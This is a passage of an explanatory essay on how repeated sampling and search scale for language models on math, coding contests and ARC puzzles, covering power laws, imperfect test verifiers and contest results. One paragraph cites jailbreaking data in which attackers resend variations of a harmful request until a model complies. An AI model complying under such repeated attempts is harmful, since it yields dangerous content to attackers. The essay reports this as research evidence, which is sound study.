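Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out something puzzling about these results. On any one problem, the chance that every sample fails shrinks exponentially with *k*. But the share of problems that remain unsolved often shrinks much more slowly, following a power law, in which each tenfold increase in samples cuts the share by the same factor. (Strictly, the power law applies to the negative logarithm of coverage, which is nearly equal to the unsolved share once coverage is high.)

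The explanation is again the mix of tasks. After *k* samples, the unsolved tasks are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*k*. Suppose that near zero the density of tasks is *Cp*ᵇ⁻¹, for some constants *C* and *b*. The share of tasks with *p* below 1/*k* is then (*C*/*b*)*k*⁻ᵇ, which is a power law. The full calculation only changes the constant:

unsolved share ≈ *C* Γ(*b*) *k*⁻ᵇ,

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. With *b* = 0.3, each tenfold increase in samples halves the unsolved share. In terms of bits, each further bit of difficulty contains 19% fewer tasks than the one before. Schaeffer and colleagues call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because a small fraction of very hard tasks determines the shape of the whole curve. They also proved the converse, that a power law in the curve implies this kind of density near zero.

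They checked the explanation on the Pythia models' MATH samples. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as expected, and the distribution of success rates across problems had the required shape. They also used data on jailbreaking, in which an attacker repeats variations of a harmful request until the model complies. Most models followed a power law here too, but attacks on one Llama 3 model succeeded much faster than any power law predicts. Attackers had succeeded on every prompt for that model within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard prompts to slow the average improvement.

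An even spread of tasks across bits corresponds to *b* = 0. It can't continue down to *p* = 0, because then there would be infinitely many bits, each containing 3.3% of the tasks. Either there is a hardest task, or the tasks must thin out as *p* falls. A straight line on a logarithmic scale must therefore be part of a curve that eventually bends.

Later work has largely confirmed this account. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same power law under mild assumptions. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) also proves that the unsolved share falls faster than any power law when very hard tasks are extremely rare. Iyengar fitted a power law to 32 samples per problem and used it to predict coverage at up to 8,192 samples on MATH and the contest problems, with an average error of 2.6 points.

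*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) reports that coverage approaches 100% minus the share of problems that the model never solves. It also reports that repeated samples on the same problem were close to independent, which supports using the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ for each task. But 10,000 failed samples are not enough to tell whether *p* is zero or one in a million. If *p* is zero, only a different model or method would help, while if it is one in a million, a few million samples would probably be enough.

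### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Coverage assumes a perfect verifier, but real tests can accept wrong programs, which are called false positives. When Li and colleagues built AlphaCode's dataset, they took 50 problems that their billion-parameter model appeared to have solved with up to a million samples, and checked one passing program for each by hand. With the tests they had collected from the contest website, which doesn't display long tests in full, 62% of the passing programs were false positives.

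To get better tests, they altered existing inputs, for example by changing a number or swapping two characters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct human solutions all gave the same output. This raised the average number of tests per problem from about 12 to 204. They also removed problems that still had too few tests. In a second check of 50 problems, 4% of the passing programs were false positives, and another 42% were correct but too slow for a real contest.

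More sampling makes weak tests a bigger problem, because it gives wrong programs more chances to pass. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and also a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, and the system submits one of the accepted programs at random. Iyengar's formula for the chance of submitting a correct program after *k* samples then becomes

(*p*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ], where *s* = *p* + *f*(1 − *p*).

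Here *s* is the chance that a sample passes the tests, whether or not it is correct. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one sample passes, and it approaches 1 as *k* grows. The factor *p*/*s* is the share of passing programs that are correct. It doesn't depend on *k*, so it is the maximum chance of submitting a correct program, however many samples are drawn. If one program in a thousand is correct and the tests accept one wrong program in a hundred, about ten wrong programs pass for every correct one. Coverage on this task approaches 100% as *k* grows, but the chance of submitting a correct program never exceeds about 9%.

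This explains how coverage can keep rising while the submitted score stalls. Suppose task difficulty again ranges evenly from 0 to 30 bits, and the tests accept one wrong program in a thousand on every task. Even with unlimited samples, the system would submit a correct program for only about a third of the tasks. These would mostly be tasks with *p* above one in a thousand, which a few thousand samples can already solve. Beyond that point, a larger search mainly finds wrong programs that pass the tests. Each halving of the fraction of wrong programs that pass would raise the ceiling by 3.3 points, so better tests also have logarithmic returns in this example.

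*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) provides some direct evidence that answers are less reliable when they take more attempts to find. It grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before one passed the checker, and human experts then re-examined the answers that had passed. The more attempts a problem had needed, the more often its answer was wrong. Language models used as judges underestimated how often the answers were wrong.

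Selection can do better than a random choice, as AlphaCode's clustering did. But if many wrong programs contain the same mistake, they form a large cluster too.

### When a weak model can't catch up

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether a weak model with unlimited samples could match a strong model with one. They used two sets of short Python problems, including the 164 that OpenAI wrote for Codex. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check whether a program was really correct. In one problem, the program had to return the positive numbers from a list. One model's solution also dropped the decimals from those numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

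If 80% of a weak model's programs that pass the tests are correct, drawing more samples can't raise its accuracy above 80%, so a model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt will always be ahead. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, and that several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with infinite compute. Most of the effect came from programming problems whose tests were poor.

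Iyengar seems to report the opposite, that tests wrongly accept more programs from stronger models. On the Codex problems, the share of *wrong* programs that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. But the comparison with GPT-4o depends on the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. A strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, so a larger share of them pass, but it makes far fewer. For example, if a model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 95% of its passing programs are correct. If another is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is about 88%.

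More samples can also make the result worse if wrong answers do harm. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on the Codex problems. In this model, 58% of the tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each try, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the system keeps trying until a program passes, these figures imply the following:

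| Maximum tries | Correct program | Wrong program | No program | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 44.9 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 47.2 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 46.1 |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 43.2 |

The system finishes nearly all the easy tasks within two tries. After that it works almost entirely on hard tasks, where most of the programs that pass are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is two tries. In experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they plotted.

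The decline depends on the penalty for wrong submissions. Without it, the system would do best by trying as often as possible, and its score would level off but not fall. For some models, false positives increased much more slowly with the number of tries, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

### Choosing by vote or by score

When there are no tests, more samples can lower the score even without a penalty. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, with the rest scattered. If the system takes many samples and submits the most common answer, it will almost always be wrong. Bay and Yearick show that voting can at best solve the problems on which the model's most common answer is correct, and that a few dozen samples are usually enough to reach that limit.

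The gap can be large. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples on MATH from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The best score from voting or a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Choosing the highest-rated answer has another weakness. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, compare the best score among the correct answers with the best score among the wrong ones. Correct answers may score higher on average, but if the scores of wrong answers vary more, a large enough sample will include a wrong answer with an exceptionally high score. Accuracy then rises at first and later falls. For scores that follow a bell curve, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

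*n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

samples. If correct answers score 2 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, this happens at about 3,000 samples. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports a related problem in searches where a verifier chooses which partial solutions to continue. They beat plain repeated sampling when the number of samples was small but eventually fell behind it, because the verifier misranked some of the solutions.

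None of these ceilings is permanent, because a system can also use compute to check candidate answers. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro check its own answers. Its results kept improving as they scaled up the method, and it overtook OpenAI's o1-Preview, a model trained to reason at length.

Repeated checks help only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges. On difficult science questions with 64 samples, using nine judgements per answer instead of one raised the score by 4.8 points. On mathematics problems it made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

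### Logarithmic returns in chess and Go

Sutton's own examples of methods that scale with compute also need a multiple of the compute for each further gain, so this need doesn't by itself count against program search. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. That is about half the difference between a master and a grandmaster. In Go, the gain was 246 points. The team behind Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, had planned its hardware using a similar estimate of 200 points.

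Chess programs still improved steadily, by about 38 points a year, because the computing power they used grew by 38% a year. The same could happen with program search. If the cost of compute falls a hundredfold per decade, as Knoop and Chollet estimate, a fixed budget pays for about 6.6 more doublings every ten years. In the example with difficulties from 0 to 30 bits, those doublings would solve another 22% of the tasks per decade, with no change to the model. Getting the same gain today would cost a hundred times as much, so logarithmic returns are a much stronger reason to look for a better model now than to doubt Sutton's long-run claim. But Thompson and colleagues warn that if hardware progress slows, the cost of each further gain will grow almost as fast as the computing power it needs.

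Program search compares less favourably with chess on verification. The rules of chess determine the winner without error and with almost no computation. Program search has an equally reliable test when a proof checker can verify the result, and extra samples can then keep helping as long as solvable tasks remain. With a fixed and imperfect set of tests, the submitted score stops improving however cheap compute becomes. In that case, program search scales in Sutton's sense only if some of the extra compute goes into better verification.

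## Coding contests from 2024 to 2026, hand-built search against trained reasoning

In both AlphaCode systems, people designed the steps for filtering, grouping and choosing programs. OpenAI built a similar system in 2024 for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly contest for school students, and later compared it with a model that used almost none of those steps. This comparison is close to a direct test of Sutton's argument.

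IOI contestants have two five-hour sessions to solve six problems worth 100 points each. Every problem has subtasks, which give partial credit to programs that work under easier conditions, such as shorter inputs. A contestant can submit up to 50 programs per problem and learns the score of each one. The final score counts the best result on each subtask.

### OpenAI's two attempts at IOI 2024

Both attempts used reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts during training, teaches them which ways of working lead to correct results. OpenAI's o1 could also run code while it worked, so it could test a program and fix its mistakes within a single sample.

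El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, describe how OpenAI trained o1 further on hard programming problems and then built a selection procedure around it. They called the resulting system o1-ioi. It handled each subtask separately:

1. Remove the other subtasks from the problem statement and sample 10,000 programs for the one that remains.
2. Have the model write programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input is valid. Collect 256 inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accept.
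3. Run every candidate on these inputs and group the candidates that give identical outputs.
4. Score each group with a trained scoring model, and subtract points for errors on the generated inputs, for failing the sample tests and for every earlier submission from the same group.
5. Submit the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask and taking the subtasks in turn.

The designers tuned the penalties by simulating submissions to earlier olympiads. Once the system had solved an easy subtask, it used that solution to check candidates for harder versions and discarded any that gave different answers on easy inputs.

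o1-ioi competed live in 2024 and scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average. When El-Kishky and colleagues allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The system had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but its selection procedure gained only 57 of the 206 points that separate random choice from submitting everything.

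OpenAI then tested o3, which had received more reinforcement learning, on the same six problems. The contest took place after o3's training data cut-off. This time the model was given each problem whole and generated 1,024 samples for it. OpenAI submitted the 50 samples that had used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, over 30 points more than o1-ioi with 10,000 submissions.

During training, o3 learned to do some of the checking itself. When it was hard to tell whether a fast program was correct, o3 often wrote a second, brute-force program, too slow for the contest but simple enough to trust, and compared the two programs' answers on small inputs. In the example that El-Kishky and colleagues print, the inputs are random strings of one to four letters, each an "a" or a "b". Even a very slow program finishes at once on strings that short, and any mismatch points to a bug before o3 has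 used up a submission. El-Kishky and colleagues report that nobody designed this strategy and that it emerged from reinforcement learning.

### Training replaced the procedure but kept the search

OpenAI also estimated ratings on Codeforces, where a lead of 400 points means the stronger competitor should finish ahead about ten times out of eleven. GPT-4o was rated 808 and o1 was rated 1673. Extra training on programming raised the rating to 1807 for o1-ioi, without any selection among its programs. Discarding programs that failed the sample tests added 285 points, and the rest of the hand-built procedure added another 122, bringing the rating to 2214. An early version of o3 reached 2724 without the procedure.

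This closely follows the pattern in Sutton's essay. OpenAI's researchers built their knowledge of the contest into o1-ioi, which helped. Within months, a model trained with more computation did better without that knowledge. Most of the benefit of the hand-built steps came from the simplest one, the filter that AlphaCode had already used.

But o3 still searched, drawing about a thousand samples per problem and submitting 50 of them. Within each sample, it could also try an approach, run the code and change course. This moved some of the search from independent samples into the chain of thought, where a new attempt can build on the failure of the last one. o3 combines the two methods Sutton recommended, search and learning, by learning how to search.

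El-Kishky and colleagues didn't try o1-ioi's selection procedure on o3's samples, so the experiment doesn't show that hand-built selection had become useless. It might have raised o3's score further. Selection was also easier for o3, which could submit about one sample in 20, while o1-ioi could submit at most one in 200. o3 had newer training data as well as more training.

An advantage of trained reasoning is that it also works on tasks without sample tests. El-Kishky and colleagues tested their models on 65 software projects from the company HackerRank that have no public tests. o1 completed 63.92% of them on the first attempt, about 13 percentage points more than GPT-4o. On a set of real software issues, o3's success rate was 22.8 percentage points higher than o1's, again without a special selection procedure.

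Other researchers have still gained a lot from designing procedures by hand. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same language model in four separate roles, which are planning the solution, writing and repairing the program, building reliable tests, and looking for inputs that make the program fail. On problems from AlphaCode's dataset, this raised the share that GPT-5.4 solved from 40.0% to 82.4%. The 40.0% is for a single pass, so the gain combines a better procedure with more computation and more testing. The system also stores memories of earlier problems and learns from rewards which ones to retrieve, but the language model itself stays fixed.

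### GenCluster and 5,000 programs per subtask

OpenAI doesn't release the parameters of o1 or o3, so outsiders can't repeat its experiments. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used models that anyone can download. Their system, GenCluster, groups programs by their outputs on generated tests, much as o1-ioi did. It then ranks the groups in a tournament, where the language model compares one program from each of two groups and picks the better one. Each group has ten comparisons against randomly chosen opponents, and GenCluster submits programs from the groups with the most wins.

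With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 50 submissions per problem, the score on the IOI 2025 problems rose from 332.27 with 50 samples per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000, above the gold threshold of 438.3. The average gain was about 17 points per doubling of samples, though the score at 5,000 comes from a single run. The best score without a submission limit rose faster, so generating good programs improved more quickly than selecting them, as with AlphaCode.

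Samadi and colleagues tried other ways to choose from the same pool of 5,000 samples per subtask. Random choice scored 300.10. Submitting programs from the largest groups, as AlphaCode did, scored 299.87. They explain that on problems this hard the model rarely writes a correct program, so agreement among programs is weak evidence of correctness. Choosing the samples with the longest reasoning, which had worked for o3, scored only 277.36, although it did help to choose programs within a group.

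A random choice from 5,000 samples therefore scored lower than GenCluster did with only 50. The extra samples helped only because the system had a good way to choose among them. People designed the tournament's format, but its verdicts come from a trained model. Ranking the programs used about as many tokens (the words or word fragments that language models produce) as writing them. Spending extra compute on verification in this way has limits. More than ten comparisons per group hardly raised the score, and in four of the 39 subtasks the best program wasn't in any of the 50 highest-ranked groups.

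The benefit of sampling also depended on the model. Of the four open models tested, only gpt-oss-120b could have reached gold with 5,000 samples per subtask, even with unlimited submissions. Qwen3-235B was ahead of two of the others with few samples but gained less from additional ones.

### Learning from the judge between submissions

A human contestant who scores 30 points on a problem can study their program and try to improve it. GenCluster instead used the scores mainly to decide when to stop working on a subtask. Two later systems from NVIDIA, where Samadi and colleagues also work, fed the scores back to the model.

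Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, used a small model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. In each round, it wrote 40 programs for a subtask. The prompt included earlier submissions with the judge's verdicts, and ideas that had worked on other subtasks of the same problem. The system scored 439.28 on IOI 2025 with up to 2,000 programs per subtask, and 507.66 with up to 5,000. On a problem that asks for a good approximate method instead of an exact one, it had over 86 points after five rounds, or at most 200 programs.

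In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) give scores for each stage of training and search, which makes the effects of the two easier to separate. They began with another NVIDIA model of the same size, which scored 130 on IOI 2025 with one sample. Training it on 1.2 million solutions, including the reasoning, that a stronger model had written for 22,000 contest problems raised the score to 280. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 291.

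They then added a five-round search procedure called GenCorrect. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs per problem, and the system submits ten whose text differs as much as possible. The next prompt contains the best score so far on every subtask and a few of the submitted programs, with an instruction to choose one subtask that still has points left. In total, the procedure uses at most 1,000 programs and 50 submissions per problem. The average score rose from 360.6 after the first round to 468 after the fifth.

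Ficek and colleagues also measured the best of 200 independent samples, with no limit on submissions. Taking 200 samples raised the original model's score from 130 to 272. Training raised it more, to 291 with a single sample. Taking 200 samples from the trained model raised its score to 461, a gain of 170 points, compared with 142 for the original model.

The same effect was clearer in a larger model, with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. After training, it scored 304 with one sample, only about 13 points more than the small model. With 200 samples it scored 505, leading the small model by 44 points, and with the five rounds of GenCorrect it scored 502. Two models with similar single-sample scores can therefore gain very different amounts from search.

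Very little of the improvement during training came from reinforcement learning, to which OpenAI had attributed o3's success. Ficek and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their method learns only from problems that the model solves on some attempts but not others, and the model gets a single reward after writing up to 255,000 tokens, which makes it hard to tell which steps helped. The small model had learned mostly from a stronger one, which had also taken computation to train.

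The value of feedback depends on how detailed it is. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a university competition, the judge only accepts or rejects a program. On the 12 problems from the 2025 finals, GenCorrect raised the small model's average only from 8.6 to 9.4, and progress slowed after the third round. Ficek and colleagues think a bare rejection gives the model less information than IOI's subtask scores do.

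### A live run at IOI 2026

For IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran their system during the contest, before the problems were public, so the answers could not have been in its training data. Training the larger model on solutions from a better teacher raised its one-sample score on the 2025 problems to 59.4% of the points.

They then stored the model's numbers less precisely, which cut the one-sample score to 52.8% but let each chip produce 3.7 times as many tokens per second. The 1/*q* rule suggests that this was a good trade. If the chance of a correct program falls by about a ninth, the search needs only about an eighth more samples to compensate, and the system could now draw nearly four times as many in the same time.

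In the final round, the system wrote up to 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200 and used generated tests to rank them, bringing the total to as many as 1,800 programs per problem. It scored 535.4 points, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant and a gold threshold of 361.12. Ficek and colleagues know of no earlier AI system that beat the top human score on an IOI problem set.

The system had the same time and submission limits as the students and no internet access. But it wasn't an official contestant, and nobody from the IOI supervised the run. It also had far more computing power than the students, using up to 760 NVIDIA chips at once.

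After the contest, five runs of the standard procedure, with at most 1,000 programs per problem, averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score falls within that range, so the larger final round may have contributed little. The lowest-scoring run would have finished just behind the best human.

### ICPC 2025 and AtCoder 2026

OpenAI has used general models for its more recent contests and published much less about how it searched. At IOI 2025, a group of its models came sixth, behind five of the 330 human contestants, within the usual limit of 50 submissions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that OpenAI hadn't trained a model specially for the contest. Samadi and colleagues list the group's score as 533.29.

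A few weeks later, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC finals, while the best human team solved 11. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. Its first choice was correct on 11 problems, and the twelfth took nine submissions. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that the system had "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". The trained model made the selections, whereas o1-ioi had relied on a selection procedure designed by hand.

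Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten of the same problems. In *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Lin and Cheng (2025) describe several copies of the model that each propose a solution, run tests, and then revise their work based on all the attempts. The contest's organizers confirmed that the programs were correct but did not examine the system that wrote them.

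Gemini solved one problem that no human team solved. The task was to fill a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible through a network of ducts, each of which could be open, closed or partly open. There are infinitely many settings, so a program can't try them all. Gemini's solution gives each reservoir a priority, calculates the best setting for those priorities, and then searches for the priorities that limit the flow most. Much of the difficulty is in finding the idea of using priorities, and a model can work towards it in steps through a chain of thought instead of having to guess it all at once.

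In July 2026, OpenAI entered an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, where 12 of the world's best competitive programmers faced five very hard problems. OpenAI sponsored the event. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the runner-up scored 4,300. No human solved problems C or E, and the other three were worth a total of 4,300 points, according to the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*.

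The system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program that scaled up the model's computation during the contest. It solved the first three problems quickly but made several failed attempts on the last two before solving problem D after about three hours and problem E later. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, observed that AI had passed the stage where it either finds a solution quickly or is completely helpless. This suggests that more time still helps a well-trained model on its hardest problems, although OpenAI hasn't published what the model would have scored with less time.

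Better models must also have contributed a lot. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the company's systems could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. In 2025 its models weren't good enough to enter this division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

### Fewer programs, longer reasoning

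The number of programs behind the best results has fallen a long way from AlphaCode's million:

| System and contest | Samples | Submissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, IOI 2024 | 10,000 per subtask | 50 per problem | 213 (gold: about 360) |
| o1-ioi, IOI 2024, limit lifted | 10,000 per problem | 10,000 per problem | 362 |
| o3, IOI 2024 | 1,024 per problem | 50 per problem | 396 |
| GenCluster, IOI 2025 | 5,000 per subtask | 50 per problem | 447 (gold: 438) |
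| Nemotron-Cascade 2, IOI 2025 | up to 2,000 per subtask | up to 50 rounds per subtask | 439 |
| GenCorrect, small model, IOI 2025 | up to 1,000 per problem | 50 per problem | 468 |
| GenCorrect, large model, IOI 2026 live | up to 1,800 per problem | up to 50 per problem | 535 (gold: 361) |
| OpenAI, ICPC 2025 | not published | one for 11 problems, nine for the last | 12 of 12 solved |
| OpenAI, AtCoder 2026 | not published | five-minute penalty for each wrong one | 5 of 5 solved |

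(For o1-ioi, El-Kishky and colleagues give 10,000 as the number per subtask in one place and per problem in another.)

Fewer samples don't necessarily mean less computation, because each sample is now much longer. AlphaCode's programs had at most 768 tokens, so a million of them come to at most 768 million tokens per problem. GenCluster allowed up to 120,000 tokens per sample, most of them for reasoning, so 5,000 samples come to at most 600 million tokens for each of an IOI problem's several subtasks.

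The measured use was lower than the second bound. Samadi and colleagues report about 7.3 billion tokens for all 39 subtasks, or 187 million per subtask and roughly 37,000 per sample. That is about 1.2 billion tokens per problem, more than AlphaCode could have written in a million programs. The tournament then used another 1.2 billion.

A sample of 37,000 tokens is about 49 times as long as AlphaCode's longest program. If every token takes the same compute, the longer sample is a better use of compute when it is more than 49 times as likely to be correct. In terms of guided search, the reasoning has to supply at least 5.6 of the missing bits. On hard contest problems, it probably supplies many more. Ficek and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 ICPC finals problems, and a single sample was correct 45.8% of the time.

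GenCorrect needed fewer tokens, partly because it gave the model whole problems instead of separate subtasks. The larger model wrote about 84,000 tokens per sample on the 2025 problems. At that length, the 1,800 samples for each problem in the live run would total about 150 million tokens. But the compute per token differs between models, and this model uses 55 billion parameters per token. At the speed that Ficek and colleagues measured, a single chip would have needed about two weeks to generate the programs for all six problems.

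Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for its ICPC and AtCoder wins, because the company hasn't published how many candidate programs its models wrote, how long they reasoned or how much computation they used. The results therefore can't show how much of the progress since o3 came from better training and how much from a larger search.

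## ARC from 2025 to 2026, evolving programs and harder puzzles

Researchers working on ARC also moved from independent samples to searches that learn from their failures. Greenblatt's 2024 system had a single round of revision. By 2025, the leading program-writing systems revised their programs repeatedly, in a loop that resembles breeding:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs for a puzzle.
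2. The computer runs each program on the example pairs and scores it, usually by the share of cells it gets right.
3. The system picks some of the best programs as parents. It shows the model one parent with its mistakes and asks for a better version, or shows it several parents and asks it to combine their ideas.
4. The new programs join the collection, and the system returns to step 2 until a program fits all the examples or the budget runs out.

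Researchers call this evolutionary program search. They call a program's score its fitness, a revision of one parent a mutation, and a combination of several parents a crossover. Older genetic algorithms change programs at random, whereas here a language model generates each change with the parent's mistakes as input.

The loop can take far fewer samples than independent sampling. Suppose a correct program depends on three ideas, and each appears in one sample in a hundred. Independent sampling has to produce all three in the same program, which takes a million tries on average. If the score rises with each correct idea, the loop can find one, keep it and look for the next, which takes about 300 tries. But a program with one correct idea may produce a grid that looks no closer to the answer, and a program that gets most cells right may follow a completely wrong rule.

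### Rules in English and a library in Python

Jeremy Berman's system wrote Python programs and led the public leaderboard in 2024. In September 2025 he switched from Python to English because of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format that ARC Prize had released that March. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, he explains that the new puzzles' rules are often too complex to express neatly in code.

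In the new system, Grok 4, a reasoning model from xAI, writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. Other copies of Grok 4 follow each set on the example inputs, and the system scores the grids they produce. If no set fits all the examples, Grok 4 revises each of the best five separately. If that fails too, the system gives it the best five together, and it writes five new sets. The system tries at most 40 sets of instructions per puzzle, compared with 500 Python programs in 2024.

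A computer runs Python exactly, but a model can make mistakes when it follows English. If Grok 4 follows correct instructions accurately on nine grids out of ten, they will pass all three examples only 73% of the time. Berman reports that reasoning models sometimes insist an object is symmetrical when it obviously isn't. Trelis writes in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that the approach doesn't work with models weaker than Grok 4.

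Eric Pang's system, described in *arc_agi*, still writes programs in Python but reuses what it has already found. Pang objects that earlier systems treated every puzzle as an isolated problem, so they had to rediscover ideas such as gravity each time. The system keeps a growing library of programs, an idea borrowed from DreamCoder. The library starts empty because Pang considered hand-built languages contrary to the bitter lesson. Grok 4 tried to write one program for each of 1,000 public training puzzles, which left a library of 538 after failed calls and invalid programs were excluded.

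For each puzzle, the system runs every program in its library on the examples and samples two, favouring those with higher scores. Grok 4 receives both programs with their errors and writes five new ones, and the system adds the best of these to the library. The system goes through the puzzles twice, so it generates ten programs for each.

*The top 2 ARC entries are by individuals* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces Pang's comparison with Grok 4 answering directly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a total cost of $3,648 for Berman's run on ARC-AGI-2, or about $30 for each of the 120 puzzles.

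| System | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 alone | 66.7% | $1.01 | 16.0% | $2.17 |
| Pang | 77.1% | $2.56 | 26.0% | $3.97 |
| Berman | 79.6% | $8.42 | 29.4% | about $30 |

Pang's system scored 10 points higher on ARC-AGI-2 than Grok 4 alone, for less than twice the cost. Berman's system scored 3.4 points higher than Pang's, for nearly eight times the cost. Pang's write-up doesn't give a score for the same ten programs without the library, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reusing old programs and how much from extra attempts.

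The cost per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 had also fallen sharply. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the newer benchmark, estimates that the o3 preview cost $200 per puzzle to score 76%. Pang's system got a similar score for about an eightieth of that. Much of the saving came from the model, since Grok 4 alone scored within ten points of o3 for about a dollar per puzzle.

### Training a model on its own search

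*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) introduces SOAR, which trains a language model on the programs from its own search, then searches again with the improved model. Berman and Pang both left the language model unchanged.

The experiments used five open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters and tested them on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Each search generated 6,000 programs per puzzle. In one version, all 6,000 were independent samples, while in the other the model wrote 3,000 samples and then made 3,000 revisions, mostly of programs that already fitted some of the examples. To select an answer, the system grouped programs by the grid they produced for the test input, gave more weight to programs that fitted the examples, and submitted the top two grids.

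The last three columns show the results of sampling plus revision after different amounts of training:

| Model size | One program | 6,000 samples | Samples plus revision | Trained on its own programs | Trained on all five models' programs | Also trained on the test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 19.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% |
| 14 billion | 1.0% | 12.6% | 19.9% | 24.5% | 39.1% | 42.8% |
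| 32 billion | 1.5% | 12.9% | 25.3% | 28.0% | 41.1% | 44.4% |
| 72 billion | 1.8% | 18.5% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 39.8% | 44.9% |
| 123 billion | 2.5% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 28.5% | 40.1% | 45.5% |

Without any training, every model solved more puzzles with revision than with plain sampling, and the smallest solved two and a half times as many. But the search then reached a plateau, with the 7-billion-parameter model no longer improving after about 5,200 programs per puzzle. Making the model larger also helped less and less, and the 32-billion and 123-billion models scored only one point apart.

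The flat part of that curve is weak evidence by itself, because going from 5,200 to 6,000 programs is only a fifth of a doubling. In a more convincing comparison, Pourcel and colleagues gave the untrained 7-billion-parameter model a budget of 12,600 programs per puzzle, which took as much compute as searching once, training the model, and searching again. The trained model did far better.

Most searches fail, leaving few correct programs to train on. SOAR creates more training data by relabelling failed programs. Suppose a puzzle requires mirroring a grid and the model writes a program that rotates it. That program would be correct for a puzzle about rotation, so SOAR runs it on the original inputs, records the outputs, and adds the result to the training data as a new puzzle with a known solution. For each original puzzle, it keeps up to 50 such programs, half from those that fitted it best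 and half from those that fitted it worst. It also trains the model on revisions that turned a wrong program into a correct one.

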